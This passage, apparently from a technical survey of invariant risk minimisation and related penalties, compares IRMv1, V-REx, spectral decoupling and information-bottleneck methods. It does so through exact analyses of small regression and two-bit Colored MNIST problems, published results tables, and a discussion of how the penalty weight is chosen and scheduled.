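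The bottleneck removes such weights under one more assumption, that each spurious feature is a linear function of the invariant features plus independent, bounded noise with mean zero. The output of a linear classifier is then the sum of a part that depends on the invariant features and a part that is only noise. If the classifier is as accurate as possible in training, the noise never changes a training prediction, so removing it doesn't reduce accuracy. Removing it also lowers the output's entropy, because the sum of two independent, bounded quantities that both vary has a higher entropy than either one. Among the most accurate classifiers, the one with the lowest entropy therefore ignores the spurious features.

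The following table summarises the results. "Works" means that the method's solutions reach the best worst-case risk, and "fails" means that at least some do not:

| Task | Invariant features | Spurious features in a new domain | ERM | IRM | IB-ERM | IB-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Fully informative | No new combinations with invariant features | Works | Works | Works | Works |
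| Classification | Fully informative | New values possible | Fails | Fails | Works | Works |
| Classification | Partially informative | New values possible | Fails | Fails | Fails | Works |
| Regression | Partially informative | New values possible | Fails | Works | Fails | Works |

The result in the regression row requires more than twice as many training domains as input dimensions, and a risk threshold low enough to exclude the null predictor. The proof for partially informative classification is narrower than the others because it covers only binary features and representations that keep or drop whole inputs.

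IB-IRM is the only method that works in every row of the table, and Ahuja and colleagues recommend it when nobody knows how informative the invariant features are. However, the table describes exact solutions, which training may not find.

### Faster learning

"Fails" in the second row means only that bad solutions exist, and gradient descent may still find a good one. In the two-bit example, ERM approaches w₂ = 0, but extremely slowly. Ahuja and colleagues compared |w₂/w₁| under ERM and IB-ERM, using the exponential loss e⁻ᵐ, where m is the margin. With p = 0.9 and λ_IB = 0.58, they give a time at which this ratio is at most 0.001 for IB-ERM but still at least 0.09 for ERM.

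These bounds understate the difference. If the weights start at zero, the ERM margins grow as ln(1 + 2pt) in the group where the bits agree and ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t) in the other, where t is the training time. The difference between the margins approaches a constant, so the ratio shrinks only as 1/ln t and would take about e¹¹⁰⁰ units of time to reach 0.001. With the penalty, both margins approach the same finite value exponentially fast, and the ratio reaches 0.001 in fewer than 20 units.

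For realistic training times, ERM therefore keeps a substantial weight on the spurious bit, even though it would converge to the correct solution in the limit. The result covers only IB-ERM on this example. Ahuja and colleagues did not analyse how quickly IB-IRM, which combines the two penalties, converges.

### Linear tests and coloured digits

The linear unit tests are small artificial problems that Aubin and colleagues published in 2021 to check whether a method finds invariant features:

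- Example 1 is a larger version of the regression problem from the section on IRM, with partially informative features.
- Example 2 imitates cows and camels, with fully informative features. The background matches the animal in 95%, 97% and 99% of the examples in the first three domains, and its features are 100 times larger than the animal's.
- Example 3 is a classification problem in which the invariant features have the same average for each class everywhere, but the averages of the spurious features change between domains. The invariant features are partially informative.

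Ahuja and colleagues chose settings by training-domain validation from 20 random draws and averaged the results over 50 data sets. The oracle is a model trained on data in which the spurious features have been shuffled. The figures are mean squared errors for Example 1 and error rates for the others:

| Test | Training domains | ERM | IRM | IB-ERM | IB-IRM | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
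| Example 1 | 3 | 13.36 | 11.15 | 12.96 | 11.68 | 10.42 |
| Example 2 | 3 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Example 2 | 6 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| Example 3 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| Example 3 | 6 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.01 |

The results largely follow the theory. The bottleneck solves Example 2, where IRM does no better than guessing, and the IRM penalty is more useful in Examples 1 and 3. But IB-IRM, the recommended method, loses nearly all its advantage on Example 2 when the number of domains rises from three to six. IB-ERM is the special case of IB-IRM with λ_IRM = 0, so a suitable pair of weights must exist, and the failure probably comes from trying too few settings. The oracle shows that Example 3 is solvable, although every method is close to guessing with three domains.

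For images, Ahuja and colleagues used a variant of Colored MNIST without label noise. The task is to recognise all ten digits, each of which has its own colour. In one training domain every image has its digit's colour. In the other, 90% do and the rest have a random colour. All test images have random colours. These are the test accuracies on this variant and three other data sets:

| Data | ERM | IRM | IB-ERM | IB-IRM |
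|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, no label noise | 60.3% | 61.5% | 71.8% | 71.8% |
| Standard Colored MNIST | 16.8% | 67.0% | 50.2% | 67.7% |
| Terra Incognita (camera traps) | 49.8% | 54.6% | 56.4% | 54.1% |
| COCO objects on coloured backgrounds | 22.7% | 18.5% | 31.7% | 25.1% |

IB-ERM has the highest accuracy, or ties for it, on the three data sets with fully informative features. On the noise-free digits, it gains more than 11 points with settings chosen by training-domain validation rather than on test data, but its accuracy is still far below the oracle's 99.0%. The Terra Incognita figures come from a single test location and three runs. On the standard Colored MNIST, IB-ERM scores 50.2%, which is what a constant prediction would score, even though its settings were chosen on test-domain data. The penalty probably suppressed the shape along with the colour.

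Neither Example 2 nor the noise-free digits quite tests the theorem that motivated the method. About 2,000 training images of digits have random colours, roughly 20 for each combination of digit and colour, so the test domain contains no new combinations and ERM should succeed according to the first row of the theoretical table. Example 2 likewise has some cows on sand and some camels on grass. ERM's poor results must come from limited data or from how training proceeds, so the result on learning speed explains the bottleneck's advantage better than the theorem about support does. The large scale of the background features in Example 2 probably matters too, as it did for spectral decoupling.

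### Variational and conditional versions

Other methods estimate the information in the representation more directly. Li, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Invariant Information Bottleneck for Domain Generalization*, use a variational approximation, which replaces an intractable quantity with a bound that a network can optimise. For each image, their encoder outputs the mean and covariance of a normal distribution and samples the representation from it. The compression penalty measures how far this distribution is from a fixed, simple one.

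Their method, IIB, also trains two predictors, only one of which receives the domain label. If knowing the domain lowers the loss, the relation between representation and label differs between domains, and an additional penalty increases. On the noise-free digits, IIB reached 74.2%, compared with 66.9% without the compression term and 69.5% without the invariance term. The spread of 4.8 points makes the gain from combining the two terms uncertain. Comparisons with other papers are even less certain, because Li and colleagues report 11.2% for ERM and 58.5% for IB-ERM on this data set, far below the 60.3% and 71.8% in the table above.

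*Conditional entropy minimization principle for learning domain invariant representation features* (2022) adds a penalty on H(Z | Y), the uncertainty about the representation that remains once the label is known. This is meant to remove variation within a class without penalising differences between classes. Combined with the IRM penalty, it raised accuracy on the noise-free digits to 85.7%. The supporting theorem assumes that invariant features vary less within a class than spurious ones. Nearly all training images of a digit have the same colour, so the assumption holds if the network extracts the digit's identity, but not if it extracts details of the handwriting.

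*Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026) uses a similar conditional penalty. It argues that compressing the input does not by itself separate label information from domain cues, because the cues may predict the label in the training domains. Conditioning on the label does not fully solve this. If the label almost determines a cue in training, the cue has little entropy left once the label is known, so the penalty hardly discourages it.

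### Label information that a new domain needs

Compression can also remove invariant features. Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, point out that a representation can support a good classifier in every domain only if it keeps all of the input's information about the invariant features. They prove that the most compressed representation that is still optimal on the training domains generally loses some of this information, except when another condition already guarantees generalisation, such as training domains that cover every combination of invariant and spurious features.

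For example, suppose either the outline or the fur of an animal alone is enough to identify it in photographs. Keeping both takes more information than keeping one, so a strong bottleneck will drop one. If it keeps the fur, the model will fail on line drawings, which show only the outline. The theorem of Ahuja and colleagues avoids this problem because it assumes that the invariant features take no new values at test time and that one linear rule on them determines the label.

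Vuong and colleagues tested the effect of the bottleneck weight on PACS, a collection of images in four styles: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Each row gives the accuracy when that style is the test domain and the other three are the training domains:

| Test domain | λ_IB = 1 | λ_IB = 10 | λ_IB = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 82.6% | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| Cartoons | 82.4% | 82.2% | 75.9% |
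| Art paintings | 89.8% | 87.9% | 85.6% |
| Photographs | 97.7% | 97.2% | 97.5% |
| Average of the four | 88.1% | 86.5% | 75.8% |

The default weight for IB-IRM is 100. At that weight, accuracy on sketches is 38.5 points lower than at a weight of 1, while accuracy on photographs hardly changes. This fits the explanation, since sketches lack the colour and texture that help identify objects in the other styles. But the experiment did not measure which features the network had discarded, and a penalty that large could also disrupt training in other ways. The sweep shows that a strong bottleneck is harmful, but it doesn't show whether a weak one helps, because there was no run at a weight of zero.

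Vuong and colleagues also compared IB-IRM with ERM on five image datasets. IB-IRM was more accurate on three of them, including PACS, where it led by 0.3 points, but it was 2.7 points less accurate on Terra Incognita and 5.8 points less accurate on DomainNet. They report average accuracies of 62.6% for IB-IRM and 63.3% for ERM. The five ERM scores they list average 62.5%, so at least one figure is wrong and the averages cannot be used to decide which method is better.

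## The four penalties on the same data

Each penalty's best results come from data that suit it, so the methods are hard to compare from their own papers. They can be compared exactly on two small problems: the regression with two noise levels, and Colored MNIST reduced to one bit for shape and one for colour. The arithmetic below is original, except for results credited to a paper. It averages over domains and uses exact expectations instead of samples. SD's penalty is half the mean squared output. IB-ERM's is the variance of the output, as in the linear theory of Ahuja and colleagues.

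### The regression with two noise levels

Here x₁ is the cause of the label, x₂ is its effect, and the noise variance σ² is 10 in one training domain and 20 in the other. For f = a·x₁ + b·x₂, the risk is

Rₑ = σ²·[(a + b − 1)² + (b − 1)²] + b².

The last column of the table gives the risk in a new domain with σ² = 10, where x₂ equals minus the label plus noise of variance 1.

| Predictor | Risk at σ² = 10 | Risk at σ² = 20 | V-REx penalty | IRMv1 penalty | Mean squared output | Risk with x₂ reversed |
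|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ alone | 10 | 20 | 25 | 0 | 15 | 10 |
| x₂ alone | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 31 | 81 |
| Pooled ERM | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.0004 | 0.34 | 29.1 | 73.6 |
| Null predictor | 20 | 40 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The causal predictor x₁ has risks of 10 and 20, each 5 from their mean, so its V-REx penalty, the variance of the risks, is 25. The error of x₂ is its own noise, which has variance 1 in both domains, so its penalty is zero. For a linear predictor ax₁ + bx₂, the penalty is 25·[(a + b − 1)² + (b − 1)²]², which is zero only at a = 0 and b = 1. With unlimited weight on the penalty, V-REx therefore selects only the spurious feature, x₂.

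Any finite, positive λ also makes V-REx put less weight on x₁ than ERM does. The V-REx minimiser always has a + b = 1, and its weight on x₁, a, solves 32a + 100λa³ = 2. This gives a = 0.063 at λ = 0 (ERM), 0.041 at λ = 100 and 0.012 at λ = 10,000.

IRMv1 does the opposite, penalising x₂ but not x₁. The best multiple of x₂ is 2σ²/(2σ² + 1), which is 0.952 in one domain and 0.976 in the other. Both are below 1, so x₂ is too large as a predictor in both domains. The derivative of the risk with respect to the scale is 2 in each domain, and the penalty is 4. The best multiple of x₁ is 1 in both domains, so its penalty is zero. As the section on IRM showed, only x₁ and the null predictor have zero penalty in both domains, and x₁ has the lower risk.

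SD and IB-ERM only shrink the output. With squared error, adding (λ/2)·E[f²] to the average risk gives

f = (pooled ERM predictor)/(1 + λ/2),

so x₂ keeps 15 times the weight of x₁ at every λ. The output has mean zero in this problem, so its variance equals its mean square and IB-ERM gives the same predictor at half the λ.

At λ = 2, the ERM predictor reaches a lower SD objective than x₁ when both can be rescaled. At the sizes in the table, x₁ has about half the mean squared output of ERM, and the objective is 30 for both. Halving the ERM predictor lowers its objective to 15.5, whereas the best multiple of x₁ has an objective of 22.5. Training can reduce the penalty by changing a predictor's size, so comparing the two at fixed sizes reveals little about the penalty's effect.

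### Colored MNIST as two bits

In the two-bit version of Colored MNIST from Kamath and colleagues, x₁ stands for shape and x₂ for colour. With the standard settings, shape matches the label 75% of the time in both training domains, while colour matches it 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. The logit is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and the loss is cross-entropy with natural logarithms.

Because the bits are independent given the label, the ERM weights are the log-odds w₁ = ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 for shape and w₂ = ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73 for colour. Each weight is also the best one for a model that uses only that feature.

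| Predictor | Loss, colour 80% reliable | Loss, colour 90% reliable | Mean loss | V-REx penalty | IRMv1 penalty | Mean squared logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape alone | 0.562 | 0.562 | 0.562 | 0 | 0 | 1.21 |
| Colour alone | 0.509 | 0.336 | 0.423 | 0.0075 | 0.0075 | 3.01 |
| Both bits (ERM) | 0.423 | 0.286 | 0.354 | 0.0047 | 0.0033 | 5.55 |
| Null predictor | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

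The ERM row shows how the penalties arise. Averaged over shape, the ERM predictor's loss is 0.149 when colour is right and 1.518 when it is wrong. The two domains mix these in different proportions:

0.8 × 0.149 + 0.2 × 1.518 = 0.423

0.9 × 0.149 + 0.1 × 1.518 = 0.286.

Half the difference between the two domains' losses is 0.068, and its square is the V-REx penalty, 0.0047. For IRMv1, the derivative of the loss with respect to the scale averages −0.173 when colour is right and 0.981 when it is wrong. Weighting these averages by how often colour is right or wrong in each domain gives 0.058 and −0.058, so the penalty is 0.0033. The logits should be larger where colour is more reliable, so the pooled solution is a compromise between the domains.

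For colour alone, the two penalties are equal. A wrong prediction has a higher loss than a right one by exactly the size of the logit, 1.73, and the derivative is higher by the same amount. Colour's reliability in each domain differs from the pooled reliability by 0.05, so both penalties are (0.05 × 1.73)² = 0.0075.

Shape alone has a mean loss 0.208 higher than ERM. Its objective is lower only when λ exceeds about 44 for V-REx (0.208/0.0047) or about 62 for IRMv1 (0.208/0.0033), with both thresholds calculated from unrounded figures. Summing the risks instead of averaging them, without changing the variance, doubles the V-REx threshold to about 89.

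At these thresholds, one predictor starts to beat another, but the best predictor already changes at smaller λ. The next table gives the exact minimisers, found by setting the gradient to zero, and their loss in the test domain, where colour matches the label 10% of the time.

| λ | V-REx: shape weight | V-REx: colour weight | V-REx: test loss | IRMv1: shape weight | IRMv1: colour weight | IRMv1: test loss |
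|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 1.10 | 1.73 | 1.38 | 1.10 | 1.73 | 1.38 |
| 100 | 1.10 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 1.43 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 1,000 | 1.10 | 0.09 | 0.59 | 1.22 | 0.16 | 0.61 |
| Unlimited | 1.10 | 0 | 0.56 | 1.10 | 0 | 0.56 |

The predicted class follows whichever bit has the larger weight. The weights cross at λ ≈ 24 for V-REx and λ ≈ 22 for IRMv1, where test accuracy jumps from 10% to 75%. Test loss improves much more slowly. At λ = 100, both methods classify as accurately as a predictor that uses only shape, but their test loss is still higher than the null predictor's 0.693 because they are too confident when the two bits agree.

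For large λ, the colour weight is roughly 93/λ under V-REx and 177/λ under IRMv1. *Fishr* (2021) reports that the original IRM experiment used λ = 91,257, which came from a random search over 50 trials. At that λ, the exact minimiser would have a colour weight of about 0.002 and a test accuracy of 75%, but the trained networks reached only about 67%. λ was already far larger than the two bits require, so the shortfall must come from something the reduction leaves out, such as imperfect digit recognition, memorisation of individual images or the course of training.

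### Why V-REx works on one problem and fails on the other

A V-REx gradient step follows a weighted sum of the domain risks, with weights that add up to one. In the two-bit problem, any such sum is the risk on a hypothetical domain where colour has reliability c. The V-REx minimiser at a given λ is therefore the ERM solution for that domain. As λ grows, c falls from 0.85 towards 0.5.

Worst-case training uses only positive weights, so it cannot bring c below 0.8, where colour still outweighs shape. Reaching 0.75, where the two bits are equally reliable, takes weights of 1.5 and −0.5. Using shape alone means reaching 0.5, which takes weights of 4 and −3 (4 × 0.8 − 3 × 0.9 = 0.5). The negative weight falls on the domain where colour is more reliable. V-REx also puts a negative weight there, because that domain has the lower risk.

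*Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) describes this as a general property of IRM. A predictor that is optimal in every training domain is also a stationary point of some weighted sum of the risks, whose weights add to one and may be negative.

The causal predictor in the regression also fits this description. With weight 2 on the quieter domain and −1 on the noisier one, the terms in σ² cancel because 2 × 10 − 20 = 0. Only b² remains, and it is lowest when x₂ has no weight. But here the negative weight has to be on the noisier domain, which has the higher risk, and V-REx gives that domain a larger weight. This moves V-REx towards a problem with even more label noise, where x₂ is even more useful. The signs of the weights therefore explain the poor results that *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* reports for V-REx in this kind of problem.

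### Penalising the size of the logits

SD never prefers shape in the two-bit problem. There are only four possible inputs, so a flexible model can choose a logit f for each. If p is the probability that the label is positive given the input, the best logit satisfies

p − σ(f) = λf,

where σ is now the sigmoid function. The solution is positive when p is above one half and negative when p is below it. The penalty therefore never changes the predicted class. When shape and colour disagree, the label follows colour in 65% of cases, so SD follows colour at every λ and has 10% accuracy in the test domain.

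Increasing λ also raises the ratio of the colour weight to the shape weight, which is the wrong direction. The ratio is 1.58 at λ = 0, 1.66 at λ = 0.01 and 1.92 at λ = 0.1, and it approaches 2.06 as λ grows. In that limit the logits are so small that cross-entropy is nearly linear in them, and the solution is a shrunken version of least squares. Kamath and colleagues give the least-squares rule for these settings. Its output is 0.889 when both bits are positive and −0.308 when shape is positive and colour is negative, which also gives a ratio of 2.06.

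The equal-margin result, by which SD can remove a spurious feature completely, does not apply to the two-bit problem. It requires a model that can give every training example the same positive margin, but in this problem examples with identical inputs can have opposite labels. If one has margin f, the other has margin −f, and the two are equal only when both are zero.

Removing the label noise reverses the outcome. If shape matched the label every time, p would be 1 for both inputs with a positive shape bit. The equation would then give both the same logit, so the colour weight would be zero for any λ above zero. The linear experiment of Puli and colleagues has a perfect feature of this kind, and SD reached 100% test accuracy there within 5,000 epochs.

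In the Colored MNIST experiment in *Gradient Starvation*, SD had 70.0% training accuracy and 68.4% test accuracy, which neither the two-bit solution nor the equal-margin result explains. The exact two-bit minimiser would score 85% in training and 10% in testing, and a network with equal positive margins would score 100% in training, so the SD network was probably not at either kind of minimum. One possible explanation is that networks change their response to strong features faster than to weak ones. When the penalty starts to shrink the logits, the response to colour may fall before the response to shape, and if training stopped at that stage, the model would follow shape.

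An experiment in *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* is consistent with this. Networks that started from a solution based only on shape moved away from it when training continued with SD. They did so even when the representation was frozen and already contained the useful features, whereas most of the other methods kept their accuracy under that condition. If the shape-only solution had been a minimum of the SD objective, training should have stayed there.

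### Mean square and variance

The mean squared logit and the variance of the logit are related by

E[f²] = Var(f) + (E[f])².

In both problems the average output is zero, so the output's variance equals its mean square. SD's penalty includes a factor of one half, so SD with weight λ has the same minimiser as IB-ERM with weight λ/2. Everything above about SD's exact solutions also holds for IB-ERM when its penalty applies to the output.

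IB-ERM and SD give different results when the classes are unbalanced. Suppose 90% of the labels are positive and the inputs contain no information. The best constant logit is ln 9 = 2.20, which predicts the positive class with a probability of 90%. Its variance is zero, so IB-ERM does not change it. SD penalises its mean square, which is 4.83, and at λ = 0.1 reduces the logit to 1.24, or a probability of 78%. The variant of SD that penalises (f − γ)² removes this difference if γ equals the average logit, because the penalty is then the variance. If each class has its own γ, equal to the average logit of that class, the penalty becomes the variance within classes, which resembles the conditional bottleneck penalty on H(Z | Y).

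Moving the bottleneck to the layer before the logits still leaves colour with the larger weight. Suppose the representation consists of the two terms w₁x₁ and w₂x₂, and a fixed last layer adds them. The penalty is then proportional to w₁² + w₂², and the colour-to-shape ratio falls from 1.58 towards 1.4 as λ grows. The ratio cannot fall below 1, because swapping the two weights would leave the penalty unchanged, and the training loss is lower when the more reliable bit has the larger weight.

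### Where the penalties agree and where they part

| Method | Regression, as λ grows | Two-bit problem, as λ grows |
|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | x₁ alone | Shape alone |
| V-REx | x₂ alone | Shape alone |
| SD | x₂ and x₁ in the ratio 15 to 1, shrinking to zero | Colour and shape in a ratio approaching 2.06, shrinking to zero |
| IB-ERM (on the output) | Same as SD | Same as SD |

All four penalties are zero for the null predictor in the two-bit problem, so a model can minimise each of them without learning anything. *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* mapped the IRMv1, V-REx and SD penalties on a version of this problem with squared error and found that all three were low near zero output. A randomly initialised network starts there, which, according to the paper, is why these methods do badly from a random start. In the regression, however, the null predictor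 has a V-REx penalty of 100, because the label's variance differs between domains.

The methods differ in which other predictors have zero penalty. The IRMv1 penalty is zero for any predictor that has the right scale in every domain, and the V-REx penalty is zero for any predictor with equal risks across domains. Both can therefore act as constraints, with arbitrarily large λ, as long as a useful predictor satisfies them. The IB-ERM penalty is a variance, which is zero only for constant outputs, and the SD penalty is a mean square, which is zero only when the output is zero. These two methods are therefore useful only at moderate λ, where the loss still affects which predictor is chosen.

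The same limit applies to IB-IRM. If the IRMv1 weight is unlimited, only x₁ and the null predictor remain in the regression. With a bottleneck weight of λ_IB on the output, the objective is 15 + 15λ_IB for x₁ and 30 for the null predictor, so the null predictor has the lower objective once λ_IB exceeds 1. In the two-bit problem, the null predictor becomes optimal at a λ_IB of about 0.11. The risk threshold in the theorem of Ahuja and colleagues rules out this solution.

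Chen and colleagues combine IRMv1 with V-REx instead, to fix the counterexample in which IRMv1's penalty is zero for a predictor that uses colour. That predictor has losses of 0.151 and 0.167 in the two training domains, so V-REx penalises it. Chen and colleagues prove that the combination leaves only the truly invariant predictors, whatever the error rate of the shape bit. But the variance of the two losses is only about 0.00007, so the V-REx weight must exceed roughly 300 before the shape-only predictor has the lower objective. If the colour flip rates were half as far apart, the weight would have to be about four times as large.

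Their proof covers only the two-bit family and does not extend to every problem. In the regression, for example, no linear predictor has zero penalty under both methods. With equal weights, the two penalties sum to 25 for x₁, 4 for x₂ and 0.34 for pooled ERM. The combined objective is therefore lower for ERM's predictor, which relies almost entirely on the spurious feature, than for the causal predictor found by IRMv1 alone, however large the common weight.

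## Choosing the penalty weight

Small problems can be solved exactly to see the effect of every value of λ, but training a network requires choosing one value and, in most published recipes, when it takes effect. Either choice can change test accuracy by 20 points or more.

### An exchange rate between loss and penalty

λ is the price of the penalty in units of training loss. At λ = 100, a change to the model that lowers the penalty by 0.001 is worthwhile as long as it raises the average loss by less than 0.1.

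The same number appears when a penalty replaces a constraint. Suppose the aim is the lowest average risk R̄(f) among predictors whose penalty is at most ε. The standard approach is to form the Lagrangian,

R̄(f) + λ · (P(f) − ε),

in which λ is the Lagrange multiplier. Its correct value depends on ε. It is the rate at which the lowest achievable risk would fall if ε rose slightly. A solver for the constrained problem would therefore adjust λ as it went, raising it while the penalty exceeds ε and lowering it otherwise. Sener and Koltun call this intractable for large networks, which is why people usually fix λ in advance. They then control the price of violating the constraint but not the size of the violation.

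IRM's constraint allows no violation (ε = 0), so no finite multiplier is large enough to enforce it. On the two-bit version of Colored MNIST, V-REx needs a multiplier λ of about 280 to keep the standard deviation of the two domain risks down to 0.01, and about 3,400 to keep it down to 0.001. Accordingly, Arjovsky and colleagues recover the constrained problem, for a fixed linear classifier, only as λ goes to infinity.

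### Why useful values differ by orders of magnitude

These are some of the penalty weight ranges that researchers have searched. Inverse Colored MNIST is a variant of Colored MNIST in which shape predicts the training labels better than colour does. Camelyon17 is a set of tissue images from five hospitals, labelled by whether they show a tumour.

| Method | Data | Values of λ tried |
|---|---|---|
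| IRMv1, V-REx | Colored MNIST | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| SD | Colored MNIST | 10 to 1,000 |
| SD | Inverse Colored MNIST | 0.05 to 5 |
| IRMv1, V-REx | Camelyon17 | 0.5 to 1,000 |
| IRMv1, V-REx | Simulated cart and pole | 0.01 to 10 |

The last row comes from *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* and the others from *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, by Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou.

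Part of the spread in λ comes from the size of the penalties. For the ERM predictor in the two-bit problem, the weighted penalty equals the average loss when λ is about 75 for V-REx, just over 100 for IRMv1 and 0.13 for SD. The value for SD is much smaller because SD squares the logits, whereas V-REx and IRMv1 square a small difference between domains.

For the same reason, V-REx and IRMv1 need a larger λ when the domains are more similar. If the difference between the colour flip rates is halved, they need about four times the λ. SD does not compare domains, so its λ would not need to change.

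The appropriate value of λ depends even on the units of the loss. Measuring cross-entropy in bits instead of nats multiplies every risk by 1.44. The V-REx and IRMv1 penalties then grow by the square of 1.44, so the equivalent λ is 1.44 times smaller. The SD penalty does not change, so its equivalent λ is 1.44 times larger. A value that worked for one loss or data set is therefore a poor guide for another.

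A large λ can also look harmless if the experimenter measures only accuracy, which depends on the sign of the logit and not its size. At λ = 10, the lowest value tried for SD on Colored MNIST, the exact two-bit minimiser has logits of at most 0.04 in magnitude, so the predicted class has a probability of at most 51%.

### Ordinary training first, then a large penalty

Most recipes change λ during training. In the published settings for IRM on Colored MNIST, the first 190 of 501 steps are effectively ERM, and then λ jumps to 91,257. *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, an independent version of the method, at first raised λ gradually. Its author then found that the original code jumps to the high value, and concluded that the important thing is to begin with ERM.

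When λ jumps, the code also divides the whole objective by λ. This leaves the minimiser unchanged but prevents the gradients from growing by a factor of up to 91,257. The penalty then has a weight of 1 and the average loss a weight of about 0.00001. With plain gradient descent, the division is the same as cutting the learning rate by a factor of λ. The Colored MNIST experiments use Adam, which scales each step by the recent size of the gradients, so the effect there is mostly temporary.

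Krueger and colleagues reused these settings for V-REx and found that the timing of the jump in λ was critical to performance. They got the best results by raising λ after about 100 epochs. An exponential schedule did significantly worse than a single jump, though its accuracy was still above 50%. They explain the timing by dividing training into two stages, in which the network must first learn features that predict the label before the penalty can select the stable ones.

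If λ rises too early, the network has learned few useful features, and the penalty pushes it towards a constant output, which has zero penalty in this problem. The network learns the colour rule within a few epochs, when accuracy reaches about 85% in training and 15% in the test domain. But its accuracy on greyscale digits keeps improving after that, so it is still learning shapes after its training and test accuracy have stopped changing.

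If λ rises too late, the network has already begun to memorise individual images. Training accuracy above 85% is a sign of this, because neither colour nor shape predicts the labels that well. Once the loss is close to zero in both domains, the risks hardly differ and their gradients are small, so the penalties have little effect. Krueger and colleagues found that ERM alone, given enough time, drives down both the V-REx and the IRMv1 penalties on Colored MNIST. The bound that Yoshida and Slavakis proved for IRMv1 implies the same. *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) also concludes from theory that IRM turns into ERM when a model overfits, and reports that IRM methods perform worse when the model is slightly larger or there is less training data.

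Krueger and colleagues propose raising λ when the gap between training and validation accuracy begins to grow, a rule that requires no test data. On Colored MNIST, with a validation set that had the same average colour correlation as the training data, this timing gave the best test accuracy. However, they derived the rule from those same training runs and say that it needs testing on another task.

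They also tuned the timing of the jump in their other experiments. In the random search on Colored MNIST with covariate shift, they drew the step of the jump from between 50 and 250, and λ from between 100 and 1,000,000. For the simulated robots, they tried jumps after 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 iterations on the cart-pole task, and chose 10,000 with λ = 1.

### Too strong to train, too weak to hold

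According to Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou, a penalty strong enough to enforce its constraint also prevents the network from learning features, so a penalty weak enough to allow learning fails to enforce it.

Zhang and colleagues trained nine penalised methods on Colored MNIST after 0, 50, 100, 150, 200 or 250 epochs of ERM. They tried five penalty weights for each method and used test accuracy to choose both the weight and the stopping point. Without ERM pretraining, all nine methods failed at every weight. IRMv1 reached 54.0%, V-REx 53.1% and SD 49.8%. Pretraining helped, but the best number of epochs varied between methods, and too many could lower test accuracy by more than 20 points. Even with the best number, every method fell short of the 72.1% that a network reaches when given only shape. These results are probably better than the methods would achieve in practice, where test accuracy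 isn't available for choosing settings.

The second half of the experiment started six methods from a network that already used only shape, and trained it further with the largest λ in each method's range. The test accuracy of all six drifted away from its starting point as the networks began to use colour. If the penalties had enforced their constraints, the networks should have continued to use only shape.

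Zhang and colleagues suggest that the penalties may be too weak, or that their constraints may have other, spurious solutions. A weak penalty is an unlikely cause for V-REx, because with a λ this large the exact two-bit minimiser relies very little on colour. Memorisation is more likely, because it lowers both the loss and the penalty, and a larger λ would not prevent it.

The Camelyon17 experiments show how unreliable tuning λ can be. Three hospitals supplied about 302,000 training images, a fourth served as the test domain, and a fifth could be used to choose settings. After ERM pretraining, test accuracy depended "very chaotically" on λ for IRMv1, V-REx and a third method. Accuracy varied much more smoothly with λ when the methods used a frozen representation that Zhang and colleagues had built to contain many different features.

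Some of the variation in test accuracy across values of λ is probably due to random differences between runs. Repeating ERM with five random seeds gave test accuracies with a standard deviation of about 9 points, so a curve over λ would look erratic even if λ had no effect. This is still a practical problem, because a difference of a few points between two values of λ is weak evidence that one is better.

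### Building a rich representation first

Zhang and colleagues' remedy is to separate the two stages completely. Their algorithm, rich feature construction (also called Bonsai), first collects a varied set of features and leaves the selection to whatever method comes afterwards. It works as follows:

1. Train a network with ERM, stopping before it overfits.
2. Split the training data into the examples that this network classifies correctly and those that it gets wrong.
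3. Train a new network from scratch to minimise the larger of the average losses on the two groups.
4. If more rounds are wanted, split the data again according to the new network, add the two new groups to the collection, and train another network on the worst of all the groups.
5. Train one final network to reproduce the predictions of all the earlier ones, with a shared representation and a separate linear layer for each. Keep the representation.

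Colored MNIST shows why step 3 finds a new feature. The first network predicts from colour, so colour matches the label in all of the examples it gets right and none of those it gets wrong. A second network that also used colour would misclassify every example in the second group. Shape matches the label about 75% of the time in both groups, because it is independent of colour once the label is known. The predictor with the lowest worst-group loss therefore uses shape, and the final representation contains both features.

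These are the test accuracies on Colored MNIST, again with settings chosen on the test domain:

| Method | After ERM pretraining | Rich representation, trainable | Rich representation, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 68.9% | 66.5% | 69.9% |
| V-REx | 69.3% | 70.3% | 69.9% |
| SD | 65.5% | 69.8% | 70.4% |
| ERM | 27.3% | 43.4% | 35.6% |

With the rich representation, IRMv1 and V-REx improve only slightly on their results with the best ERM pretraining, but they no longer require guessing the right number of pretraining epochs. ERM still does badly with this representation, so the penalty is needed to make the model rely on shape rather than colour.

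The second network already relies on shape, but using it alone would be unreliable because the second-easiest feature to learn is not always the stable one. Zhang and colleagues tested predict-then-interpolate (PI), a method that looks for this second feature, on both versions of the data. It reached 70.9% on Colored MNIST but only 51.0% on Inverse Colored MNIST, where the stable feature is the more predictive one. V-REx on the frozen rich representation reached 84.0% there, and ERM 71.7%.

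On Camelyon17, two rounds of feature construction raised ERM's accuracy from 66.6% to 78.2%, with settings chosen on the training hospitals. IRMv1 reached 78.0% and V-REx 77.9% on the same frozen representation. The penalties therefore added nothing once the features were available, which is also likely why the curves over λ became so smooth. The first two networks reached only 66.6% and 73.2% alone, so the gain came from combining their features.

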